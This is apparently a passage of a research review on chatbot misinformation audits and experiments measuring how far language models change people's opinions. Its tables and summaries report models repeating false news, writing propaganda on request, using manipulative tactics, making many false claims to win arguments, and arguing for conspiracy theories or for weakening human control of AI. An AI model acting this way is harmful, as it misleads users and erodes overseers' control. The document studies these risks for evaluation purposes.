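Results for single chatbots rest on even less evidence. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate of false answers rose from 7% to 17%, or from two answers to five. ITdaily repeats a warning that one month's results may give a distorted picture.

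NewsGuard has since moved to quarterly rounds. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a false rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots, close to the 2025 average. The public page of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) names the chatbots but gives no overall rate. These figures show no sign of a large improvement by January 2026, although developers were reporting big cuts in factual errors over the same period.

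### What web search changed

NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, when a model without web search usually has no information about them. Web search lets the chatbot answer, but its answer depends on what has been published by then. It can find fact-checkers' work if they have covered the claim, but otherwise most of the pages it finds may repeat the falsehood. An article in Lawfare calls topics with little reliable coverage "data voids" and contrasts them with the massacre in Bucha, Ukraine, where every leading chatbot except DeepSeek rejected the Kremlin's denials.

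In June 2025, social media posts falsely said that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during its war with Israel, and the British newspaper *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au repeated the story. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact (Talbot and Olson, *AI False Claims Monitor*, 2025). NewsGuard scores the two outlets at 75 and 100 out of 100 for reliability, so a chatbot that used only reputable sources could have made the same mistake. NewsGuard refuted the story by checking flight histories and writing to the flight-tracking company. A chatbot that only searches published pages can't write to the company.

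NewsGuard blames web search for much of the rise in false answers, but it didn't test the same chatbots with search turned off. Developers had also changed their chatbots to decline fewer questions, as Axios notes, and the two changes overlapped. Perplexity was already built around web search in August 2024, when it debunked every claim, yet a year later it gave false answers to 14 of 30 prompts. The addition of search can't explain that increase, though harder claims, worse sources or changes to Perplexity could. Claude's rate of false answers, meanwhile, stayed at 10%.

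NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich that supports part of NewsGuard's account. Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Access to search also doesn't seem to make chatbots decline questions they can't answer accurately. Eight AI search tools were generally bad at this in a test published by Columbia Journalism Review, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones.

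### Propaganda and everyday news

In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they asked one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots corrected the claim about the monastery. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

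That is higher than the 65% of August 2025, but NPR left out several chatbots that had done badly then. NewsGuard's August results for five of the six chatbots NPR tested (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Claude) imply an average debunk rate of 71%. The August round also included requests from "malign actors", which NPR didn't use, and some of NPR's stories were months old, which gave fact-checkers more time to respond. State propaganda may be harder to debunk than NewsGuard's usual mix of claims, but the NPR test is still only weak evidence that chatbots had improved.

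NPR counted a response as a debunk only if it started with a correct answer, examined the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. It called a response that did only some of this "muddled" and counted it as a failure. Meta AI, for example, presented a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France as a French magazine's reporting, then mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Google objected that many of the failed responses gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. Both objections may be right, but someone who read only the first paragraph of a response like Meta AI's would still be misinformed.

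NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, a baseline that NewsGuard's monthly rounds don't have. Here, an answer failed if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated it uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, even though the rule probably favoured search engines. A page passed if just one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood, whether or not anyone would click on it. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links, with large differences between Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo.

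The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a follow-up to an earlier BBC study. Broadcasters in 18 countries, 22 in all, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity everyday questions, such as what the Ukraine minerals deal is. According to the German broadcaster DW, the journalists used the same criteria as the BBC and didn't know which assistant had written each answer.

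The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's study of February 2025 to 37% in the second round, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The 37% presumably covers only the answers comparable with the BBC's study, because *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives 45% for all the answers. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers and major inaccuracies 20%, so many of the problems weren't false claims. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports similar results from a Polish repeat in January 2026.

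The broadcasters' questions are closer to ordinary use than NewsGuard's, and their sample of nearly 3,000 answers in 14 languages is much broader. But the assistants had only about eight months to change between the first two rounds. Also, 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, mostly with sourcing, so a fix to how one product cites its sources could change the overall figure substantially without making any model more truthful.

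The wording of questions also affects accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots whose accuracy on emerging news was fragile when prompts were imperfect. People who have just read a false story are likely to write such prompts when they ask about it.

### Separating the training from the product

According to its website, NewsGuard sells AI companies similar tests and access to its database of false claims, so it benefits when chatbots appear to need them. The NPR test eases this concern somewhat because NPR graded the answers itself, although NewsGuard supplied the stories and fact-checks. Wack independently audited some of the same chatbots with similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates.

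A bigger problem for studying safety training is that NewsGuard's headline rate combines honest questions with requests for propaganda. In August 2025, the chatbots gave about 105 false answers to 300 prompts, 100 of which came from "malign actors". They may have misled the other users only about five times in 200, if they wrote every falsehood the malign actors requested, or more than half the time, if they refused all those requests. Developers would need to train the chatbots to refuse in the first case and to get facts right in the second.

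The scoring has a similar problem. A developer may have trained its model to refuse to write propaganda, but a refusal that doesn't refute the claim appears to count as a non-response, which raises the broader failure rate. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends using all three kinds of prompt on the grounds that real users include people with agendas and people who deliberately spread falsehoods. That is a good reason to test all three, but it doesn't justify combining the results into one rate.

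The GPT-4 test is better evidence about training than the later audits are, because neither version of ChatGPT searched the web and the prompts and false stories stayed the same. It shows that GPT-4's safety training had not taught the model to decline these requests, though the rise from 80 to 100 may have come from better instruction-following. By 2025, a change in a chatbot's results could also come from its search tool, its instructions or the pages it found.

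Audits from different years are hard to compare, even if they reuse the same claims. NPR reports that Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data. An old claim therefore becomes easier for each new model. Fresh claims avoid this, but they make one round harder than another. Testing an old and a new model on the same fresh claims on the same day, with and without search, would avoid both problems, but it couldn't separate the effects of safety training from those of other changes between models.

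## Experiments on how far models change people's opinions

NewsGuard's analysts thought GPT-4's false stories were more convincing than GPT-3.5's, but they based this on their own reading of the stories. Other researchers have measured how much language models change people's opinions, in experiments with tens of thousands of participants. In the largest study, a conversation with a model moved opinion on a political issue by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Newer models are often more persuasive, although the difference between two versions of the same model can be larger than the difference between two generations.

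### How the experiments work

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to test 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, then rated it again. The researchers chose the model and its persuasion strategy at random and told the model which side to argue.

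A change between the two ratings isn't enough to show persuasion, because people may reconsider an issue simply because a survey asks about it. The researchers therefore assigned some participants at random to a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is

$$\text{effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{treated}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

where each *ȳ* is a group's average agreement with the model's side at the end. If the treated group ends at 58 and the control group at 48, the effect is 10 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, and the first ratings let the researchers adjust for differences that arose by chance.

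Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. Experiments in which people only read a message therefore understate how persuasive a chatbot can be.

### Size and training

To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same simple chat training to open models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining added 1.83 points to the persuasive effect. When they included commercial models, the figure was 1.59 points, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.13:

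$$\text{effect} \approx a + 1.59\,\log_{10} C$$

Here *C* is the computing power and *a* is a constant. A model with 100 times the computing power should therefore persuade people by about 3.2 points more. But among the commercial models alone, the researchers found no reliable relationship with size:

| Model | Estimated pretraining compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
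| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok 3 (beta) | 12 | 9.05 |

The March version of GPT-4o was the most persuasive of the four. It beat the August version by 3.1 points in these figures and by 3.5 in a direct comparison. By the formula above, achieving the same gain through size alone would take roughly 90 to 160 times as much computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gain to post-training, which assumes that the two versions share a base model, as their name suggests. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so the gain could have come from training in helpfulness, style or anything else.

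The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Fine-tuning two open Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations increased their effect on opinions by only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn, the Llama models wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This added 2.32 points on average. It raised the effect of the 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August version of GPT-4o.

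The reward model resembles the one used in RLHF, but here it only chose between replies and didn't change the Llama models. It added just 0.63 points on average to commercial models, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got nearly the opposite result. They trained a small Llama model in three stages: on conspiracy web pages, then on persuasive arguments, then on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. The last stage, a form of preference optimisation, teaches a model to favour the stronger argument without a separate reward model. In all, 835 Americans read personalised texts on ten issues from one of these models or GPT-4, or neutral texts:

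| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral texts | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy training only | 0.103 |
| Persuasive arguments added | 0.178 |
| Preference optimisation added | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on arguments increased the change in people's opinions by 73%, or 0.30 standard deviations, while preference optimisation added almost nothing, perhaps because it used the same collection of arguments. The gain from argument training is hard to interpret because Dalmiere and colleagues didn't test the Llama model before its conspiracy training. The conspiracy training may have damaged the model's ability to argue, and the argument training may have partly restored it.

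It is also surprising that GPT-4 was no more persuasive than neutral text, since GPT-4o's written messages shifted people's opinions by about 7 points in the British study. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their study, and their data violated some assumptions of the statistical test they had planned. Their result is weak evidence against the much larger British study, but it does suggest that how well each training method works depends on the data and the starting model.

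Neither study varied safety fine-tuning on its own, so nobody can say from them whether it makes models more or less persuasive.

### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared ways of instructing a model to persuade. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the user's moral values, or to draw out the user's views before arguing, were less persuasive than those given the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

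The researchers think that models persuade by making many checkable claims in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims and found that strategies with more claims were usually more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. When told to give information, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

Choosing replies with the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.30 points each, those would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained, so the chosen replies must also have been more persuasive for some other reason, such as better-chosen claims.

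The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims, and the table shows how several changes affected persuasion and the share of claims it rated accurate:

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward model chooses replies (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.2 |
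| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.26, not significant | +4.9 |
| Instruction to invent facts (Llama 405B) | −0.73, not significant | −2.5 |

The instruction to give information lowered accuracy as well. With it, 62% of the March GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

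Accuracy was fairly high overall, at 81% of claims, and it rose with size among the open models with identical training. Commercial models varied much more. In one experiment, GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more than 30% of the time, about as often as the Llama model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older, had an error rate about 13 percentage points lower in the same experiment. In both comparisons between OpenAI models, the newer one was less accurate. This is compatible with the company's reports of falling factual errors, because those tests measure whether models answer correctly, while these models were instructed to win an argument.

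The automated fact-checker's ratings correlated well with those of two professionals (0.84). However, the 198 messages the professionals checked all came from the August version of GPT-4o, so the automated ratings may be less reliable for other models. GPT-4.5's accuracy differed by 12 to 16 points between the two experiments under similar instructions, which makes comparisons across experiments unreliable. The two comparisons of OpenAI models were each made within a single experiment.

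False claims were probably a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. Telling the largest Llama model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, and conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model could in principle persuade just as well with true claims, but the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, which moved opinions by 15.9 points, made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, with 16.0% inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

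### What developers tested

In 2024, Anthropic compared successive Claude models by asking people how far they agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, persuasiveness rose within families of models, and Claude 3 Opus could match human writers when given suitable instructions. OpenAI tested GPT-4 and o1 on people. Singh, Singla and colleagues report in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) that both companies found larger models more persuasive, but they criticise the tests for using small groups and few topics.

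Singh and colleagues challenged the link between model size and persuasiveness. They trained small models on pairs of similar company tweets, one of which had drawn more likes. In their tests, these models outperformed models 13 to 100 times larger, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Likes are a poor measure of changed opinions, but the result fits the later finding that targeted training can make up for a large difference in size.

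OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, began in 2023 with four tracked categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three and omits persuasion. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the related problems need solutions across society.

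In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found that reasoning unconvincing. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for regulation or for its other policies. The change removed a commitment to track persuasion across model generations, and the best later comparisons come from outside researchers.

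### Newer models against advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements in the United States. It measured the share of people who supported the side being argued, so its results aren't comparable with changes in average agreement on a 100-point scale. On letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a video advertisement by 13.5. On opposing a $15 minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, though the advertisement's figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study.

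That earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), used Claude 3.5 and found no significant difference between persuasion by chatbots and by humans. The change is consistent with newer models being more persuasive. But people also spent far longer with the chatbot than with an advertisement, which lasts 30 to 60 seconds. The median conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

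Chen, Kalla and Le ran one experiment in August 2025 and another in November with newer models. In August each chatbot argued the same side to everyone, while in November it argued against each person's existing view, so the raw effects of the two experiments aren't comparable. Grok 4 took part in both, however, and can serve as a yardstick. This table shows how many points each model was ahead of Grok 4, calculated from the published effects:

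| Older → newer model | Immigration, older → newer | Minimum wage, older → newer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +3.6 → +7.3 | +3.2 → +6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | +0.2 → +3.8 | −1.0 → +3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 | +2.1 → +3.2 | +1.4 → +2.9 |

All six leads grew, which suggests that the newer models were more persuasive, but the evidence is modest. On the minimum wage, each increase has a standard error of up to about 2.5 points, so none is clearly distinguishable from chance. The increases also all depend on the same results for Grok 4, so if Grok happened to do badly in November, every other model would appear to have improved.

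These experiments also weaken the case that models persuade mainly by giving information. Chen, Kalla and Le gave models the same instruction as Hackenburg and colleagues, to provide information, and found no overall benefit. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In conversations rated by GPT-5.2, citing sources and numbers was almost unrelated to opinion change. Urging the user to act, such as by signing a petition, had the strongest positive relationship with it.

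A chatbot may urge people to act because they already seem persuaded, so the link between urging and opinion change doesn't show what caused the change. The ratings also measured how prominent sources and numbers were, not how many claims a chatbot made. The drop for GPT-5 is harder to dismiss because the instructions were randomly assigned. It shows that a method can work on one generation and backfire on another.

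Safety training did little to stop any of this. The chatbots agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation in August and in all but one in November. This is unsurprising, since arguing about the minimum wage doesn't violate ordinary content policies.

### Newer models against expert people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with several groups of people. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a model. The effects are on the 100-point scale:

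| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then used 54% more checkable claims, but the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

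The researchers then made the AI write at a debater's pace and length, about 50 words every 92 seconds instead of nearly 300 words almost instantly. This limit eliminated its lead over the coached debaters and cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

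This supports the information account better than the American experiments do, but the limit changed the length, speed and number of claims all at once. A long, fast reply might persuade people partly by leaving them less time to think of objections. The human persuaders also had to type every message from scratch, so a campaign worker who could paste in prepared text might do better.

Participants were poor at detecting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Persuasiveness can therefore rise without an increase in falsehoods, but users can't be relied on to notice when falsehoods do increase.

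### From paid surveys to ordinary life

Paid participants telling researchers what they seem to want to hear is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because part of it persisted in surveys a month or more later. In the British study of 2025, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median of about ten months, while the human effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. AI's lead over people also shrank to 1.5 points, so these effects matter most if the conversations happen shortly before a decision or are repeated.

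Attention is a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments pay people to receive the message, then measure whether they accept it. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points but only one person in 20 would have it voluntarily, the average change across everyone is half a point. Participants in the 2025 British study stayed for seven turns on average, although they could leave after two without losing their fee. That shows some interest in the conversations, but all of them had already agreed to take a paid survey.

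*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more natural setting with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

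The covert figure depends on how often people raised the topic as well as on how well the chatbot argued, so it doesn't show that covert arguments are weak when people encounter them. The result also shows that a very persuasive model may have little influence if its users mostly talk about other things. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument.

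Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to these models, but that there is no evidence of large effects outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also argues that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence. Their argument counts against very large effects, but a shift of a point or two would be hard to detect without a control group, so the lack of public evidence for a small effect is weaker evidence against it.

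In election experiments described in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about one in ten opposition supporters in Canada and Poland changed their stated voting intention after talking to a chatbot, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, a senior author, cautions that stating an intention is not the same as voting.

Two later studies measured actions. In the contest with canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots raised the share of people who signed a real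 petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. People counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website.

So models can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when the action takes little effort. But the conditions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With only 15 combinations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible. However, the results for individual strategies also suggest that the two effects don't go together. In the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people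 who didn't yet support the cause, while the effect on signing was mainly among people who already did. A new model that does better in an opinion experiment may therefore be no better at getting people to act.

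## Whether fewer harmful outputs make up for greater persuasiveness

A new model that writes harmful text less often but more persuasively could do less harm than the old one, or more. One way to compare the two changes is to treat the harm from persuasive text as a product:

$$H = N \times c \times e \times R$$

Here *N* is the number of requests for harmful persuasion, *c* is the compliance rate, *e* is the average effect of one output on a person who reads it, and *R* is the number of people each output reaches. Suppose *N* and *R* stay fixed while compliance falls by a fraction *x* and the effect grows by a factor *g*. Then

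$$\frac{H_{\text{new}}}{H_{\text{old}}} = (1-x)\,g$$

and the harm stays the same when *g* = 1/(1 − *x*):

| Cut in compliance | Rise in effect that would cancel it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11-fold |
| 27% | 1.36-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold |
| 82% | 5.6-fold |
| 95% | 20-fold |

Most measured differences in persuasiveness could offset only a small cut in harmful outputs. The two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues tested moved opinions by 8.62 and 11.76 points, a ratio of 1.36. Choosing replies with a reward model raised a small Llama model's effect about 1.5-fold, enough to offset a cut of a third. No difference in that study comes near the 5.6-fold rise needed to offset the 82% cut that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. Starting from 8.62 points, such a rise would mean an average shift of 48 points, which would require nearly everyone who began in the middle of a 100-point scale to end up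 certain.

This calculation is only illustrative, because OpenAI's 82% covers every kind of disallowed content, most of which has nothing to do with persuasion, and the opinion shifts come from ordinary political issues. The formula also treats many small shifts as equal to a few large ones. If only people whose beliefs shift a lot do harm, a small rise in the average matters more. Suppose individual shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. Raising the average from 8.62 to 11.76 then increases the share of people who move at least 50 points from 1.9% to 2.8%. That is a factor of about 1.45 instead of 1.36, still far below 5.6.

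### Retries, volume and switching

Safety gains shrink when users keep asking. In the earlier example of 20 tries, a fivefold cut in compliance per try reduced the user's chance of success only 2.6-fold. A 2.6-fold rise in the output's persuasive effect would cancel that reduction.

The benefits of fewer harmful outputs also shrink if the refused requests would have done little harm anyway. For example, a model might comply with 80 crude requests whose outputs each have an effect of 1, and 20 subtle ones whose outputs each have an effect of 10. If it learns to refuse only the crude ones, its compliance rate falls by 80% but the total effect falls by only 29%.

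People can produce more text when it is cheaper to make. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after its operators adopted AI tools. The site doubled its output and its articles stayed as persuasive, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. If volume doubles, harmful outputs would need to be 2.8 times as effective, instead of 5.6 times, to cancel an 82% cut.

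But doubling the number of articles doesn't necessarily double the number of readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a pro-Russian operator who generated seven tweets with one prompt, six of which appeared on different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. This was one batch and not an experiment, but the 2,600-fold difference in views is far larger than any measured difference in persuasiveness.

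Switching to another model is a bigger problem for the calculation. If users take a share *s* of the newly refused requests to another model, whose outputs have *k* times the old model's effect, then

$$\frac{H_{\text{new}}}{H_{\text{old}}} = (1-x)\,g + x\,s\,k$$

If a new model produces 82% fewer harmful outputs but each is 1.36 times as persuasive, harm falls by 75%, provided that users whose requests are refused don't switch to another model. In the British study, the small Llama model, before any training for persuasion, was about 70% as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. If half the refused requests go to a model like that, harm falls by 47%, and if all of them do, it falls by 18%. If they all go to a model as persuasive as the old one, harm rises by 7%.

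Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* reports that CopyCop, a Russian influence network, now writes articles with uncensored models that it runs on its own machines, instead of using commercial services. The models are probably two variants of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 (Recorded Future, 2025).

In another case, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same person asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, so OpenAI concludes that the operation went ahead without ChatGPT. The person's reports also mentioned locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such users may use different models at different points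 in their work.

The refusal may still have made the campaign worse or slower. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views and most of the posts got no response, but the operation might have done just as badly with ChatGPT's help. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* accepts the general point about switching, saying that some of its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

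A newer model can be both more compliant and more persuasive. In NewsGuard's 2023 audit, GPT-3.5 complied with 80% of requests for false stories and GPT-4 with 100%, a 1.25-fold increase. If GPT-4's stories were also 1.36 times as persuasive, the product of compliance and persuasiveness would have grown by about 70%.

### How willing models are to persuade

FAR.AI's persuasion test measures compliance directly. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) wrote 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, arguments for weakening human control of AI, and extreme harm such as mass murder or torture. They told each model to persuade a simulated user who initially rejected the statement. GPT-4o played the user and judged whether each reply tried to persuade. GPT-4o's labels matched those of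 human reviewers 84% of the time.

Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics, and most tried on conspiracy theories. They differed much more on extreme harm. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini almost always refused to persuade on these topics, while GPT-4o tried in 59 of 100 cases. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same 100 acts, it refused every time. With other models as judge or simulated user, GPT-4o's attempt rate ranged from 56% to 74%, so the contrast doesn't depend on the judge.

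The 2026 repeat by Kowal and colleagues shows how much the topic affects whether fewer harmful outputs can make up for greater persuasiveness. On extreme harm, GPT-5.1 produced harmful outputs less than 10% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4o. Persuasiveness would have to rise about sixfold to cancel that reduction of at least 83%. On conspiracy theories and human control of AI, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of the time, up from about zero for earlier models. A 1.18- to 1.25-fold rise in persuasiveness would cancel that improvement, and this is smaller than the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o.

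By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro at its low reasoning setting tried to persuade on extreme-harm topics about 2.6 times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the total effect would rise unless each attempt were about 60% less effective.

Google measured both factors for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often, whether or not its instructions suggested them. In a study with 610 people, Google found no statistically significant difference in how well the two models changed beliefs or behaviour. This is weak reassurance because, as Kowal and colleagues point out, the odds of a change in belief roughly doubled on average, and the margins of error were too wide to tell a doubling from no change.

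*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. In the study, Gemini 3 Pro discussed public policy, finance or health with people in Britain, the United States and India. The 10,101 participants included a control group who read information cards. The finding suggests that a developer that halves the number of manipulative replies can't assume it has halved their effect.

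All these tests told the model to persuade. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, removed that instruction and tested whether a small Qwen model would do it anyway. They then fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 arguments for harmless claims, having excluded the deliberately deceptive ones. The share of replies that argued for the statement changed as follows:

| Topic | Before | After |
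|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Extreme harm | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |

A company that trains a model to sell products or encourage healthy habits might cause a similar change by accident. This would add harmful outputs that nobody requested to the formula, and training the model to recognise harmful requests wouldn't prevent them. But Chang and colleagues tested one small model and one set of training data, with another model as grader, so it isn't clear whether this happens in large commercial models.

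### Arguing for conspiracy theories

The experiments that come closest to measuring compliance and effect together are about conspiracy theories. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that talking with a model durably reduced people's belief in such theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to theories about current events.

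Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the same method works in reverse. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model. The researchers randomly told the model to argue for or against the theory. They also allowed it to lie, except in the study that required accurate claims. Afterwards, they informed deceived participants of the deception and corrected the false claims.

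The table shows what happened when models had instructions to argue for the theory. Belief runs from 0 to 100, and the average change includes conversations in which the model refused:

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
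| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

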